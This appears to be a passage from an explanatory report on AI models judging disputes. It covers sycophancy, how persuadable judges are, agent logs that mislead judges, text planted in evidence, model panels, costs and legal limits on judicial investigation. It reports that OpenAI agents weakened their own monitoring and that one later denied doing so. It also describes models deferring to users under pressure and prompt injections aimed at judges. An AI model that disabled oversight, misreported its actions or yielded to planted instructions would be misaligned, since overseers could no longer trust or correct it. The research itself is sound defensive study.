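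Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on four newer models with 1,000 conflicts from the same collection. They tested each model through its API, the interface developers use to build on a model, and through its public chat app. The table gives the share of conflicts in which the model cleared both narrators.

| Model | API | Chat app |
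|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Chat apps add instructions and other features, but Klem and Peters could not tell which of these caused the differences. An operator should therefore test a judge in the exact set-up that will decide real cases, because a good result for the same model in another product is weak evidence that it will do well in this one.

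Three of the four models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so a judge that reasons first might do better. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) found less of this behaviour in DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model.

Another precaution is to hide from the model which side is asking. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) used 60 disputes over matters such as loans, inheritance and shared property, each told from both sides on the same facts. The researchers compared a model's support for a position when the user held it and when the other party did, and found that blinding the model reduced the bias. A dispute service can easily blind the model by submitting the case itself and calling the companies A and B. But neutral names don't remove loaded wording from the companies' own statements,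 and Setia and colleagues saw a hint that just describing a task as authorised can sway a judge.

Suppose a hotel files a complaint against a travel firm. If both sides respond, a model that relies on their submissions reads both accounts at once and can't agree with both. One side's framing is more likely to sway the model if the travel firm never answers, or if the model investigates for itself and starts with only the hotel's complaint. So framing is at least as great a threat when the model investigates as when it relies on what both parties submit.

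### What a better advocate is worth

Hearing both sides doesn't help if one side argues much better. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured this advantage using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The judges in those cases had disagreed, so a competent lawyer could defend either result.

Four models of different ability wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty judges, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, then received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate should have won about half its cases if the quality of the argument made no difference. They defined a judge's persuadability for a pair of advocates as

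$$p = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of cases each advocate won, and *n* is the number of cases. If one advocate wins 75 out of 100, *p* is 0.25. The maximum is 0.5, when the same advocate wins every time.

The stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of cases on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90%. The range was 66% to 73% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge and 73% to 79% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek's non-reasoning model was the easiest judge to persuade. All of these are 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently.

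The study can't show that the judges decided wrongly, because these cases had no agreed answer and the better argument may have deserved to win. The evidence on whether it did is mixed. Giving an advocate the arguments that lawyers had used in the real case helped it slightly in all eight comparisons, so the judges seem to respond to substance at least a little. Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments. Like the judges, both rated GPT-5.1 highest, but the judges consistently put GPT-4o last and neither graduate did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the pairs, so their opinions are not a firm standard either.

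In *Judge Dread?*, Suttle (2026) warns that a persuadable judge gives an advantage to whoever can afford the best advocate, human or AI. Suttle also points out that nobody knows whether human judges are any harder to sway, since finding out would require experiments on judges.

The advocate who made more points won 55% to 59% of the time before the four Qwen judges, but only 43% to 45% before Gemini 3 Pro. A party that knows which model will decide its case can therefore adapt its filing to that model, and the advantage is larger if the other side doesn't know.

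### Argument and pressure

A judge that cannot change its mind isn't giving anybody a hearing, and it will miss points that only a party would think of. The judge that advocates influence least is therefore not necessarily the safest choice. The parties also chose this judge to decide, so it has to form its own view of what they say. Its decision shouldn't depend on who speaks first, how confident they sound or how often they repeat themselves.

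Low persuadability can also be a sign of a bad judge. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was the least persuadable judge on average in Suttle and Lillis's main experiment. In a follow-up, the model changed its verdict in 58% of cases when they reversed the order of the two sides. It apparently couldn't tell a strong argument from a weak one, so the stronger advocate gained little.

Reversing the order of the arguments changed 11% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts, the smallest share of any model tested. That may be little more than ordinary inconsistency, because the model also departed from its usual answer in 8% to 11% of runs when it had no arguments to read.

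In another experiment, Suttle and Lillis separated the effect of argument from the effect of pressure more directly. Each model first decided a case without any arguments. They then gave it GPT-5.1's argument for the opposite result, either alongside the case as if for the first time or as the user's reply to the model's earlier answer. The table shows how often the verdict changed. The ranges cover two versions or reasoning settings of each model.

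| Judge | Case presented afresh | Reply to the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7–11% | 10–11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17–19% | 6–11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11–18% | 55–66% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 74–76% | 46–59% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way to the same argument far more often when a user seemed to be disagreeing with it. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, by contrast, were more likely to stick to an answer they had already given. Neither tendency is related to the merits of the case. If a party objects to a draft verdict, the service might do better to send the objection and the other side's reply to a fresh copy of the model than to continue the same conversation.

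DeepSeek's 74–76% also shows the risk of hearing only one side. A second party gives the judge something to weigh the first party's argument against, and Suttle and Lillis think this largely neutralises sycophancy because the judge no longer has a single user to please. A second party doesn't help when one advocate is much stronger, or when neither side knows the decisive fact.

### A complaint that steers the search

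Most complaints contain assumptions. Suppose the hotel complains that the travel firm "ignored the fee on 15 reservations", which assumes that the firm owed the fee. An investigating model that accepts this assumption will check whether the firm paid, find that it didn't, and perhaps never open the change history, which shows that the hotel added the fee after confirming free cancellation. The model would then reach the wrong verdict even though every record it read was genuine.

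Models often accept such assumptions. Cheng and colleagues gave them 3,777 advice-forum statements that took something doubtful for granted, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". The models left the assumption unchallenged in 86% of cases. Some models challenged more assumptions when the statements were retold in the third person, but they still accepted most of them.

The 86% may be too high, because GPT-4o did the grading. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o largely agreed with human experts. But when Klem and Peters had it grade a different set of posts for the same fault, it found the fault in 53% of a sample of 100 answers, while two people found it in 31% and 36%. People seeking advice may also want sympathy more than questions about their account. Nobody has measured how often a false assumption in a complaint misleads a model that is investigating a dispute.

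An operator can reduce the risk by having the model draw up its checks from the contract before it reads the complaint. The contract requires a reservation to carry a fee, so the model has to find out when each fee was added. The operator can also ask the accused party to suggest checks, but this works only if the party suspects what is missing, and some parties in Block and Parker's experiment did not.

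### When the log reports success

An agent's log can mislead a judge even when the judge can see evidence that contradicts it. In *Don't Read the Log*, Jian Xu (2026) studied systems in which an agent makes a video and a model checks whether it shows what the user ordered. The test set had 109 short clips. The required event, such as a woman drinking from a mug, happened in 50 of them. In the other 59 it did not. For example, the woman might only hold the mug.

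Xu tested each judge on the same frames without a log, with a log that reported success, and with a log that described a different event. The table shows how often each judge accepted the clip.

| Judge | Event missing, no log | Event missing, log reports success | Event present, log contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 78% | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19% | 90% | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7% | 83% | 0% |
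| GPT-5.4-mini | 12% | 14% | 90% |

The three Qwen judges are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The log misled the largest about as easily as the smallest. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, tested on fewer clips, were as hard to mislead as GPT-5.4-mini. Without a log, these closed models had error rates similar to the Qwen judges', so they were not clearly better at watching the clips. Xu suspects that the open-weight models learned in training to treat tool logs as authoritative.

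This matters for disputes because a company that wants to keep its records private may prefer a model it can run on its own computers. The Qwen judges still accepted 41% to 63% of the failed clips even when told to use only the frames.

A weak judge's verdict can also mislead a stronger judge. The largest Qwen judge accepted 25% of a set of failed clips when given a plain log, and 69% when the log also contained the 8-billion-parameter model's verdict. If a weaker model screens disputes before a stronger one decides them, the stronger one should probably not see the first verdict.

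*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that judges of web agents can trust an agent's stated reasoning over the observable evidence, even after a warning.

### Showing each check only the evidence that can settle it

Xu's remedy, *least-privilege judging*, shows the judge only the type of evidence that can settle each check. The judge sees only the frames when checking whether the woman drank from the mug, and only the log of the agent's steps when checking whether the agent made a plan before it generated the clip.

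Xu tested this in a simulation that started from 36 failed clips. If the judge rejected a clip, the agent could try again. With the log in view, the 8-billion-parameter judge approved every final clip, but only 28% showed the event. With least-privilege judging, 86% did. For the largest judge, the figure rose from 75% to 92%. Although the agents were not trying to cheat, the judge had accepted most of the failed clips, so the agents never tried to repair them.

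The average cost of a case tripled for the smaller judge, because the agent now had to redo the failed clips. Accuracy on the four questions about the agent's steps stayed at 89% or higher, though it fell slightly on one.

In the hotel dispute, the model would check the booking database for the time of each cancellation and the log of the travel firm's agent for the firm's instructions. It would make both checks without access to the agent's later explanation for cancelling. The judge would read that explanation only when deciding a question such as what the agent told its owner.

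This remedy requires someone to decide in advance which records can settle which question, and a mistake there can hide important evidence. The judge can detect some violations, such as the deletion of documents in Setia and colleagues' tests, only by combining sources. A final step could compare the findings from each source, but it would add another point at which the account could influence the result.

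### Denials and falsified records

A judge could also question the accused agent, but the answer may be worthless without a record to check it against. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring. One of them later denied it. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that the incidents happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not class them among its most severe.

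A judge who relied on the agent's denial would have cleared it, whether the agent lied or was mistaken about its own history. The incident also shows that an agent may interfere with the monitoring a judge would use to check its account, which is a good reason to record its actions somewhere it can't reach.

Companies can also tamper with records. The hotel runs its own booking database and could change the terms before the judge looks. An investigating model might trust the result of its own query more than a document the hotel had filed, even though the hotel controls both. Setia et al. and Shi et al. tested their judges on records that no opposing party had doctored, so the high recall in some of those tests doesn't measure how often a model would notice a forgery.

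The best defence is to compare records from independent parties. If the hotel and the travel firm have identical copies of a message, neither could easily have forged it alone. If the copies differ, at least one is false, and the judge may need a third from the company that delivered the message to determine which. Two records from the hotel, such as its database and its agent's log, are much weaker confirmation because the hotel could alter both.

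Which procedure is safer depends largely on who holds the records. If an outsider holds at least one of the important records, investigation is probably harder to manipulate, because the parties can't choose what the judge sees. If one party controls all the records, investigation may even make things worse, because information that would clearly be the hotel's version in a filing can look like a neutral finding once the judge has fetched it.

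### Text planted in the evidence

A record can also contain prompt injections aimed at the judge instead of the agent, such as an instruction to clear the accused.

Xu's experiment gives some indirect evidence of the danger. When captions inside the failed clips falsely described the event as happening, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 27% of the clips instead of 12%, although a false log had hardly affected it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 didn't change their verdicts on the smaller sets. The captions made false claims but didn't give instructions, so a planted instruction could have a smaller or larger effect.

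Blurring the text in the frames removed the effect on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge in a related test. Blurring works for videos but not for contracts and message threads, where the text is the evidence. Read-only tools can keep a misled judge from damaging the records, but the judge may still skip an important log or reach the wrong verdict.

Both kinds of judge read material written by the parties, but in a case decided on filings, the opponent reads the same documents and has a strong incentive to report a suspicious passage. An investigating judge may open hundreds of logs that neither side's lawyers have seen, including some written by outsiders. This makes it more vulnerable to text planted to manipulate it, unless it shows the parties what it read before it decides.

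### Panels of different models

A panel of models might be harder to manipulate than a single model, since models have different weaknesses. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* recommends such panels, based on an experiment with 99 real disputes between customers and Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. Human jurors had already decided the cases through Kleros, a decentralised arbitration service.

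ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the human jurors' results. When the researchers replaced Opus 4.7 with the newer Opus 4.8, 11 verdicts changed, ten of them in favour of the company. No correct answers were available, so the experiment can't show which model was right. The three people who wrote the article run or oversee Kleros, which already uses panels, so they have an interest in the recommendation.

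Choosing the model is therefore another way to manipulate the outcome under either procedure. A company that writes its customers' contracts could name the model most likely to favour it. An update to the model could also change the results, even if nobody intended that. Wolters Kluwer suggests approved lists of models, disclosure of the exact version, and a right to challenge the choice.

Many of the reversals occurred because the newer Claude is stricter about the burden of proof. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about 60 dollars on a card that had been dormant for years, and the company produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. The older version ruled for the customer. The newer one agreed that the company's defence was weak but held that the customer had not proved the claim. Shin's argument suggests that the company should have had to prove authorisation,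 since it was much more likely to have the evidence. A dispute service could avoid some of these differences by stating exactly who has to prove what.

A panel helps less if most of its members lean the same way. Suppose ChatGPT 5.5 and the two versions of Claude had decided the 99 cases by majority vote. The two Claudes both sided with the customer in only four cases, and ChatGPT did so in three, so the panel could have ruled for the customer in at most seven, half as many as Opus 4.7 did alone. Majority voting can remove the effect of one member's unusual leaning, but the majority can also outvote a member that is right.

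Adding models with the same weakness doesn't help either. A panel of Xu's three Qwen judges would have accepted most of the failed clips when the log reported success. An operator should test candidate models on the same set of manipulated cases and choose models that fail on different cases. Panel members should also vote before they see one another's verdicts, or a single weak judge could mislead the rest.

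## What does each procedure cost, and who pays?

A panel of models costs more than a single model, and a judge that opens every log costs more than one that reads a short file. Whether the extra protection is worth the money depends on how much it costs to decide the case, how much the parties spend preparing it, and how much wrong verdicts cost.

A file-reading model is cheap to run because it reads only what the companies submit. The companies have to find the evidence themselves, and they duplicate much of each other's work. In the hotel dispute, each searches its own copy of the message thread, studies the contract, and writes an argument about what "free cancellation confirmed" meant. In US discovery, the side that produces documents usually pays for producing them, so a party can cheaply impose large costs on its opponent by making a broad request.

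An AI judge that investigates for itself searches for evidence once, and whoever runs it pays for the model, the tools and secure access to the records. A state can cover this cost with taxes, as France does for its investigating judges, and a private service can charge fees. But an agent can write a complaint for almost nothing, and each complaint starts an investigation that somebody else pays for. A service could discourage frivolous complaints by asking for a small deposit, refunded if the complaint had some basis.

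### An arms race over 6,000 dollars

The economist Gordon Tullock argued that much of what litigants spend goes to waste, because each side's spending largely cancels out the other's. His 1980 model of a contest shows how this can happen. Suppose the hotel spends *h* on its case, the travel firm spends *f*, and the hotel's chance of winning is its share of the total:

$$P = \frac{h}{h+f}$$

If the amount in dispute is *V*, the hotel gains *VP* − *h* on average. It keeps spending until another dollar raises its expected award by only a dollar, which happens when

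$$\frac{Vf}{(h+f)^2} = 1$$

The travel firm faces the same problem, so both companies spend the same amount, *V*/4. With 6,000 dollars at stake, each spends 1,500, and together they spend half the amount in dispute. Each has a 50% chance of winning, the same as if both had spent 10 dollars. But if the travel firm alone cut its spending to 10 dollars, its chance would fall below 1%.

Cheaper AI advocates may not reduce what the companies spend. In the model, spending depends on the stake, not on the price of a page of argument. If pages become ten times cheaper for both companies, each buys ten times as many and still spends 1,500 dollars, and the judge has ten times as much to read. A page limit would limit the judge's reading, but the companies could still spend the money on testing drafts against a copy of the AI judge.

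Francesco Parisi compared the two procedures in this way in *Rent-Seeking through Litigation* (2002). The parties have less reason to spend if the verdict depends partly on the judge's own investigation. In a simple version, the judge's findings settle the case with probability *w*, whatever the parties spend, and the contest settles it otherwise. Each party then spends (1 − *w*)*V*/4. If *w* is one half, the hotel and the travel firm spend 750 dollars each. Together they spend 1,500 dollars less than they would without an investigation, so an investigation that costs less than that lowers the total bill.

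This version leaves out the main benefit of the parties' spending, which is that it can turn up evidence. If the travel firm's 1,500 dollars uncovers the message that proves the waiver, the money was not wasted. For this reason, relying on the parties does better in other models. Dewatripont and Tirole's two advocates were cheaper to motivate than a single investigator, and Demougin and Deffains found that the adversarial procedure costs society less for any given level of justice. Tullock's argument is probably strongest when both sides already have the records and pay only to argue about them. In the experiments with a fixed file, such arguing added little.

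### What an investigation costs to run

The computing for an investigation can cost very little. In the desktop tests by Setia and colleagues, the judge that inspected only the state cost an average of 51 cents per case with GPT-4.1 and 4 cents with a DeepSeek model. An investigation took about a minute and a half with GPT-4.1 and two and a half minutes with DeepSeek.

GPT-4.1 cost more than DeepSeek, but its verdicts weren't noticeably better. Of the 73 cases that both models judged, only GPT-4.1 was right in 7 and only DeepSeek was right in 9. GPT-4.1 also reached its step limit in 10 of its 75 investigations.

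When the judge also had the agent's trajectory, the cost fell to 27 cents with GPT-4.1 and 2 cents with DeepSeek, because the judge searched less. An operator who wants to save money this way should first check that the judge doesn't miss more violations when it searches less.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compared the same models with and without tools on a different task, spotting faulty citations in research papers, such as invented works or real works with the wrong authors. The table shows some of the results, with costs estimated from token counts and list prices.

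| Judge | Cost per 1,000 citations | Faulty citations caught | Correct citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone | $1.55 | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | $5.61 | 97% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | $3.00 | 78% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a rule-based checker | $13.25 | 99% | 43% |

Adding tools multiplied the cost by 2.2 to 4.4, depending on the model and the tool, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the gains were not proportionate. Sonnet with the checker caught nearly every faulty citation, but it also flagged more than three times as many correct ones as Sonnet alone. The gain in recall may be smaller than the table suggests. When the researchers reran Sonnet alone four months later with the same prompt, it caught 92% of the faulty citations and flagged 16% of the correct ones.

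The false alarms arose largely because the models tended to flag a citation as soon as one database had no record of it, although every database lacks many real papers. Kim and colleagues reproduced the problem with a simple program that searched three databases. When the program flagged every citation missing from at least one database, it caught 84% of the faulty citations but also flagged 73% of the correct ones. When it flagged only citations missing from all three, it flagged 5% of the correct ones but caught only 25% of the faulty ones.

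An investigating model could make the same mistake in a dispute. It might find no waiver in the booking database and conclude that the hotel never granted one, when the hotel may have done so in the message thread.

False alarms take up reviewers' time, and they make up a larger share of flags when violations are rare. If 2% of citations were faulty, about one in nine of Sonnet's flags would be correct without the checker, but only about one in 22 with it. With the checker, a reviewer would have to read more than twice as many flags to find each faulty citation.

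### What the parties pay for a case

The fees for an actual arbitration are far higher than these computing costs. Under its rules for AI-assisted cases, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) charges the claimant a single sum at the start to cover its own fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The case is not properly filed until the claimant has paid. In its announcement of the service, the AAA promises speed and efficiency but gives no price.

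The AAA's prices for ordinary cases give some idea of what the service has to compete with. It offers faster procedures for commercial claims of up to $100,000 and two-party construction claims of up to $150,000, with filing fees that depend on the value of the claim. If the arbitrator charged $1,500, for example, that fee alone would be a quarter of the hotel's $6,000 claim, or ten times the $150 at stake in a dispute over a single room.

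For construction claims between $150,000 and $300,000, the AAA's *Construction Arbitration Fee Schedule* lists administrative fees of $1,650, $1,700 and $2,000 at successive stages, or $5,350 in total. These fees don't include the arbitrator's pay. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the arbitrator can divide both costs between them in the award, so the side that pays first may get some of its money back.

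Consumers pay less. The AAA's *Consumer Arbitration Rules* (2024) cap the filing fee for an individual claimant at 225 dollars, which is still more than the price of one hotel room. The AAA's *Consumer Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures Administrative Fee Schedule* (2026) keeps the 2024 arbitration costs in force.

Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) claim much larger savings in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*. They say that Fortuna Arbitration's AI arbitrator, Arbitrus, cuts the cost of resolving a dispute from 100,000 dollars to a flat 10,000. This is a vendor's claim, since Gandall and McLaren are Fortuna's chief executive and chief technology officer.

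An example from Gandall and colleagues suggests a smaller saving for modest disputes. They imagine an efficient human arbitrator who charges 500 dollars an hour and spends 21 hours on a case worth less than 75,000 dollars. The arbitrator's bill is 10,500 dollars, before lawyers' and administrative fees. They say Arbitrus could do the job for half as much, including administrative fees, which doesn't match the flat price of 10,000 dollars. Either price would be too high for the hotel dispute, because 5,250 dollars is nearly the whole claim and 10,000 dollars is well above it.

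For people who already pay a human arbitrator more than 1,000 dollars, a 51-cent investigation adds almost nothing to the bill. The price matters much more to a company that checks every run of its own agents. With 100,000 runs a day, the company would pay about 4,000 dollars a day at 4 cents a run and 51,000 dollars at 51 cents.

### When does an investigation pay for itself?

An investigation is worth adding if the violations it catches save more money than the search and the extra false alarms cost. Let *p* be the share of cases with a real violation, Δ*R* the gain in recall, and *M* the cost of missing a violation. Let *k* be the price of investigating one case, Δ*A* the increase in the false-alarm rate, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. The investigation pays if

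$$p\,\Delta R\,M > k + (1-p)\,\Delta A\,F$$

In desktop tests by Setia and colleagues, adding the state judge to the trajectory judge and counting a finding by either raised recall by about 10 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 10.5 points. The investigation cost about 4 cents with DeepSeek. The table applies these realistic values to 1,000 cases.

| | 1% of cases are violations | 20% of cases are violations |
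|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 10 | 200 |
| Extra violations found | 1 | 20 |
| Extra false alarms | 104 | 84 |
| Cost of investigating | $40 | $40 |
| An investigation pays if a miss costs more than | $40 plus 104 false alarms | $2 plus 4.2 false alarms |

For the investigation to be worthwhile at a 1% violation rate, a miss must therefore cost roughly 100 times as much as a false alarm, plus $40 for the searches. At a 20% rate, a miss must cost only about four times as much as a false alarm, plus $2, because the investigation finds 20 times as many extra violations while the number of innocent cases that could produce a false alarm is only about a fifth lower.

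Suppose a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm for $5. If 1% of cases involve violations, the investigation is worth its cost when a missed violation costs more than $560. If 20% do, the threshold is $23. Using GPT-4.1, at 51 cents a case, raises the 1% threshold from $560 to about $1,030, so the choice of model matters when violations are rare.

A false alarm costs much more when it leads directly to a payment. Wrongly ordering the travel firm to pay 6,000 dollars costs about as much as wrongly denying the hotel that amount. If the two mistakes cost the same, and ignoring the few cents for the search, this investigation is worth adding only if more than 51% of the accused broke the rule. The same tool could therefore be worth using to screen a company's own agents but not to decide who owes money.

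The result also depends heavily on the setting. In the file-system and browser tests, the two judges together caught 94% of the harms, compared with 53% for the trajectory judge alone, and neither raised a false alarm. If an investigation there also cost 4 cents, investigating would save money at a 1% violation rate whenever a missed violation cost more than about 10 dollars. But these tests included few harmless cases outside the browser, and the state judge gave no verdict on many of the harmless browser cases. An operator should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on its own ordinary cases before investigating all of them.

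### Cheap rules first

An operator can use *triage*, which means sorting cases with quick checks and investigating only those that are doubtful or serious.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, describe a language for writing such checks. A program compares the agent's tool calls with a set of rules, without asking a model for an opinion. One rule requires every search to lead to a citation at some later point:

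$$G(\text{search} \rightarrow F\,\text{cite})$$

*G* means "always" and *F* means "eventually". A rule can also cover every item in a list. For example, the travel firm could require its agent to read the terms of each of the 40 reservations before cancelling it.

The program can check a finished run or check each tool call before it goes through. It could block a cancellation if the agent had not read the terms, which might prevent the dispute. It can check other rules, such as a requirement to cite a source, only at the end of the run, because the agent may still comply before then.

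These checks can find violations even when the agent's answer is correct. In one test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but satisfied only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its tool calls. A judge that looked only at the answers would have missed nearly all of these violations.

AgentLTL combines the results into a score:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the broken rules}}{\text{total weight of all the rules}}$$

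If three rules have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the agent breaks the one with weight 3, it scores 0.7. An adjudicator needs the list of broken rules more than the score, because an agent could get 0.7 for skipping a formality or for paying the wrong person.

Experts have to write fixed rules, and an agent can satisfy a badly written rule without doing what its author wanted. For example, one of Elkoussy and Perez's rules requires every name, file path and number in an answer to appear in something the agent retrieved. An agent that refuses to answer passes automatically, because its response contains nothing to check.

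Kim and colleagues tested a form of triage on citations. Their rule-based checker decided 882 of 1,119 cases and sent the other 237 to a model with tools. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as that model, the combination caught 99% of the faulty citations and wrongly flagged about 4% of the correct ones. When Sonnet judged every citation and could use the same checker as a tool, it caught just as many faulty citations but wrongly flagged 43% of the correct ones.

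Triage can also be cheaper. If the 237 difficult citations cost as much to check as the average one, the model's share of the cost would be about $2.80 per 1,000 citations instead of $13.25. But the accuracy figures are probably a best case, because the researchers developed the checker alongside the test. Sonnet left 84 of the 237 citations undecided, and the results count all of these as flagged, although an adjudicator should not treat an undecided accusation as proven.

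Triage can work even when violations are rare. Suppose a company has 1,000 runs, 10 of which contain violations. Its rules pick out 40 doubtful runs, 8 of which contain violations, so the violation rate in that group is 20%. Assume that an investigation improves recall and adds false alarms at the same rates as before.

| | Investigate all 1,000 | Investigate the 40 doubtful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of investigating | $40 | $1.60 |
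| Extra violations found, on average | 1 | 0.8 |
| Extra false alarms, on average | 104 | 3.4 |

The company keeps most of the benefit and avoids nearly all of the extra false alarms. It should still investigate some runs that look ordinary if a missed violation would be very costly. Suppose an agent handles medical records, a missed leak costs $100,000, and a false alarm costs $50 to review. Even at a 1% violation rate, the cost of a missed leak is far above the threshold of about $5,240, so the company should investigate every run.

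Triage fails if the rules clear the wrong cases, as the ready-made checks in the file-system tests often did. A company could guard against this by also investigating a random sample of the runs its rules cleared.

Setia and colleagues suggest running the investigating judge once over a wide range of tasks and having developers turn the violations it finds into new fixed checks. For example, if the judge finds that an agent copied private files to an unexpected folder, the developers can write a check that covers every folder. The company pays for the investigation once and can reuse the check on later runs at little cost.

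## How can a judge investigate and still give both sides a hearing?

Suppose an investigating model opens the hotel's change history and sees that the hotel added a cancellation fee to 15 reservations the day after its agent wrote "free cancellation confirmed". The model concludes that the hotel secretly changed the terms, and it rules for the travel firm. But the hotel might have been able to explain that the original booking confirmation listed the fee and that an employee was only correcting a mistake in the database.

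The main legal objection to a judge who investigates in private is that parties have a right to answer the evidence against them. Requiring the judge to share the results before deciding can protect that right while still allowing the judge to search.

### What the law lets a judge look up

The American rule is the strictest. The American Bar Association, a national lawyers' organisation, publishes a model code of conduct for judges, which states can adapt. The code's *Rule 2.9 Ex Parte Communications* bars judges from investigating the facts of a case independently. They may consider only the evidence presented and facts open to *judicial notice*, meaning facts that nobody could reasonably dispute. They must also make reasonable efforts to keep court staff from breaking the rule.

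In December 2017, the association's ethics committee applied this rule to internet searches in Formal Opinion 478. The ABA Journal's *May judges search the internet for facts?* describes one of the committee's examples, a lawsuit over unpaid overtime. The restaurant's lawyer argues that its limited opening hours mean the worker can't have worked more than 40 hours a week. The judge doubts this and looks online, where the restaurant is listed as open 15 hours a day, seven days a week. The search breaks the rule because the hours are central to the claim. The judge should have asked the parties for evidence of the hours, which would have let the restaurant explain, for instance, that the website was out of date.

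Under the committee's test, which McGuireWoods' *ABA-478* quotes, information that matters to the outcome needs "testing through the adversary process". Judges may still research the law and read about subjects unrelated to their cases. But an investigating model mostly looks up who did what and when, so a US judge who sent one into the hotel's database would probably break the rule, as they would by sending a law clerk.

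The committee also worried that information judges find online can be short-lived, biased or false, according to the American Judges Association's *I Will Just Look it Up on the Internet* (2018). This objection is weaker when an AI judge queries a company's own database, although a model can misread those records too. Gurevich's *How Far Can the Bench Go?* quotes an Illinois ethics opinion that warns judges about court indexes in which several people have the same name. A model could similarly retrieve another customer's reservations.

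The American rules allow a judge to consider some outside information if the parties can respond. A judge may get written advice on the law from a neutral expert, but must first tell the parties who the expert is and what the advice will cover, and must let them respond to the advice. A judge who accidentally receives improper information about the substance of a case must promptly tell the parties and let them respond. The retired judge McKoski says in *Opinion warns against judges doing online research on facts related to cases* that the same applies to judicial notice. It is less clear whether any of this binds arbitrators, a question Gurevich raises but does not settle.

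German civil judges have a more active role, and section 139 of the code of civil procedure requires them to tell the parties how they are approaching the case. If a party has plainly overlooked a point or thought it unimportant, the judge can base the decision on it only after raising it and giving the party a chance to respond. The same applies when the judge sees a point differently from both parties. The only exception is for minor side claims.

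In the hotel dispute, both companies might argue only about which rooms the message covered, while the judge thinks that an AI agent's chat message can't count as written agreement. The judge would have to tell them so before ruling. The judge must give this notice as early as possible and record it in the file, which is the only accepted proof of notice. A party that can't answer immediately can ask for more time. The *German Code of Civil Procedure* also provides a remedy, in section 321a, for a party whose right to a fair hearing the court has violated.

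The closest German equivalent to an investigating model is probably the court-appointed expert. According to *Legal Evidence in Germany*, the court must share its instructions to the expert with the parties. They can object to the written report and send further questions, and the court can order a new report if it finds the first one unsatisfactory.

Article 3 of the Prague Rules Working Group's *Rules on the Efficient Conduct of Proceedings in International Arbitration* (2018), known as the Prague Rules, encourages arbitrators who follow the rules to establish the facts themselves. The group's members came from around 30 countries, mostly civil-law ones, and wanted arbitrators to manage cases more actively. After hearing the parties, arbitrators may request documents, appoint experts, inspect a site or take any other step they consider appropriate, but the parties keep the burden of proof.

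Article 3 requires the arbitrators to hear the parties before they investigate, but it has no express rule about the results. An expert's report must go to both sides, and either side can have the expert questioned at a hearing. For other investigations, the parties rely on their general right under Article 1.4 to a reasonable opportunity to present their cases. The rules for an AI judge should explicitly give both companies a chance to respond to the results, because a model may run dozens of queries in a few minutes and can't sensibly consult them before each one.

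The Prague Rules are not a neutral consensus. Stephens-Chu describes as "somewhat partisan" their underlying assumption that common-law practices are what makes arbitration inefficient.

### Complaints about users on Discord

*From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the legal distinction to Discord, a chat platform where users run their own communities. Most community moderators are volunteers. When one user reports another, a moderator typically both collects the evidence and decides the case, much like an investigating judge with no separate trial court.

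The researchers interviewed five moderators (for 93 minutes on average) and seven users who had reported somebody or been reported (for 47 minutes on average). They used the interviews, earlier studies and legal theory to redesign the process, then considered how people might abuse each new feature.

Users were frustrated that they could see little of the investigation and had little influence on it. Moderators sometimes contacted the accused or witnesses without asking the complainant, who might fear retaliation. Users usually couldn't choose who handled their case, even if they thought a moderator was biased against them. The accused often learned only which rule they had broken, not which message had broken it, and had to appeal to find out more.

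Letting the parties run the whole case would put too much work on the moderators, who have little time and usually no training. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that moderators keep investigating but give users more control over parts of the investigation.

In their main proposal, *progressive disclosure*, the complainant first shares a limited part of a private conversation and hides sensitive details. The moderator can ask to see a hidden passage but must explain why it matters and what will happen if the complainant refuses. A refusal makes the evidence less credible and may end the case. Other people in the conversation could flag a misleading omission without revealing the text. To prevent forged screenshots, the platform could let users forward the original message with its time and the sender's account number.

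An investigating model could use progressive disclosure with the hotel. The hotel might first give it a log with the prices hidden. The model could then ask for the entries just before "free cancellation confirmed" and explain that they may show which rooms the agent meant.

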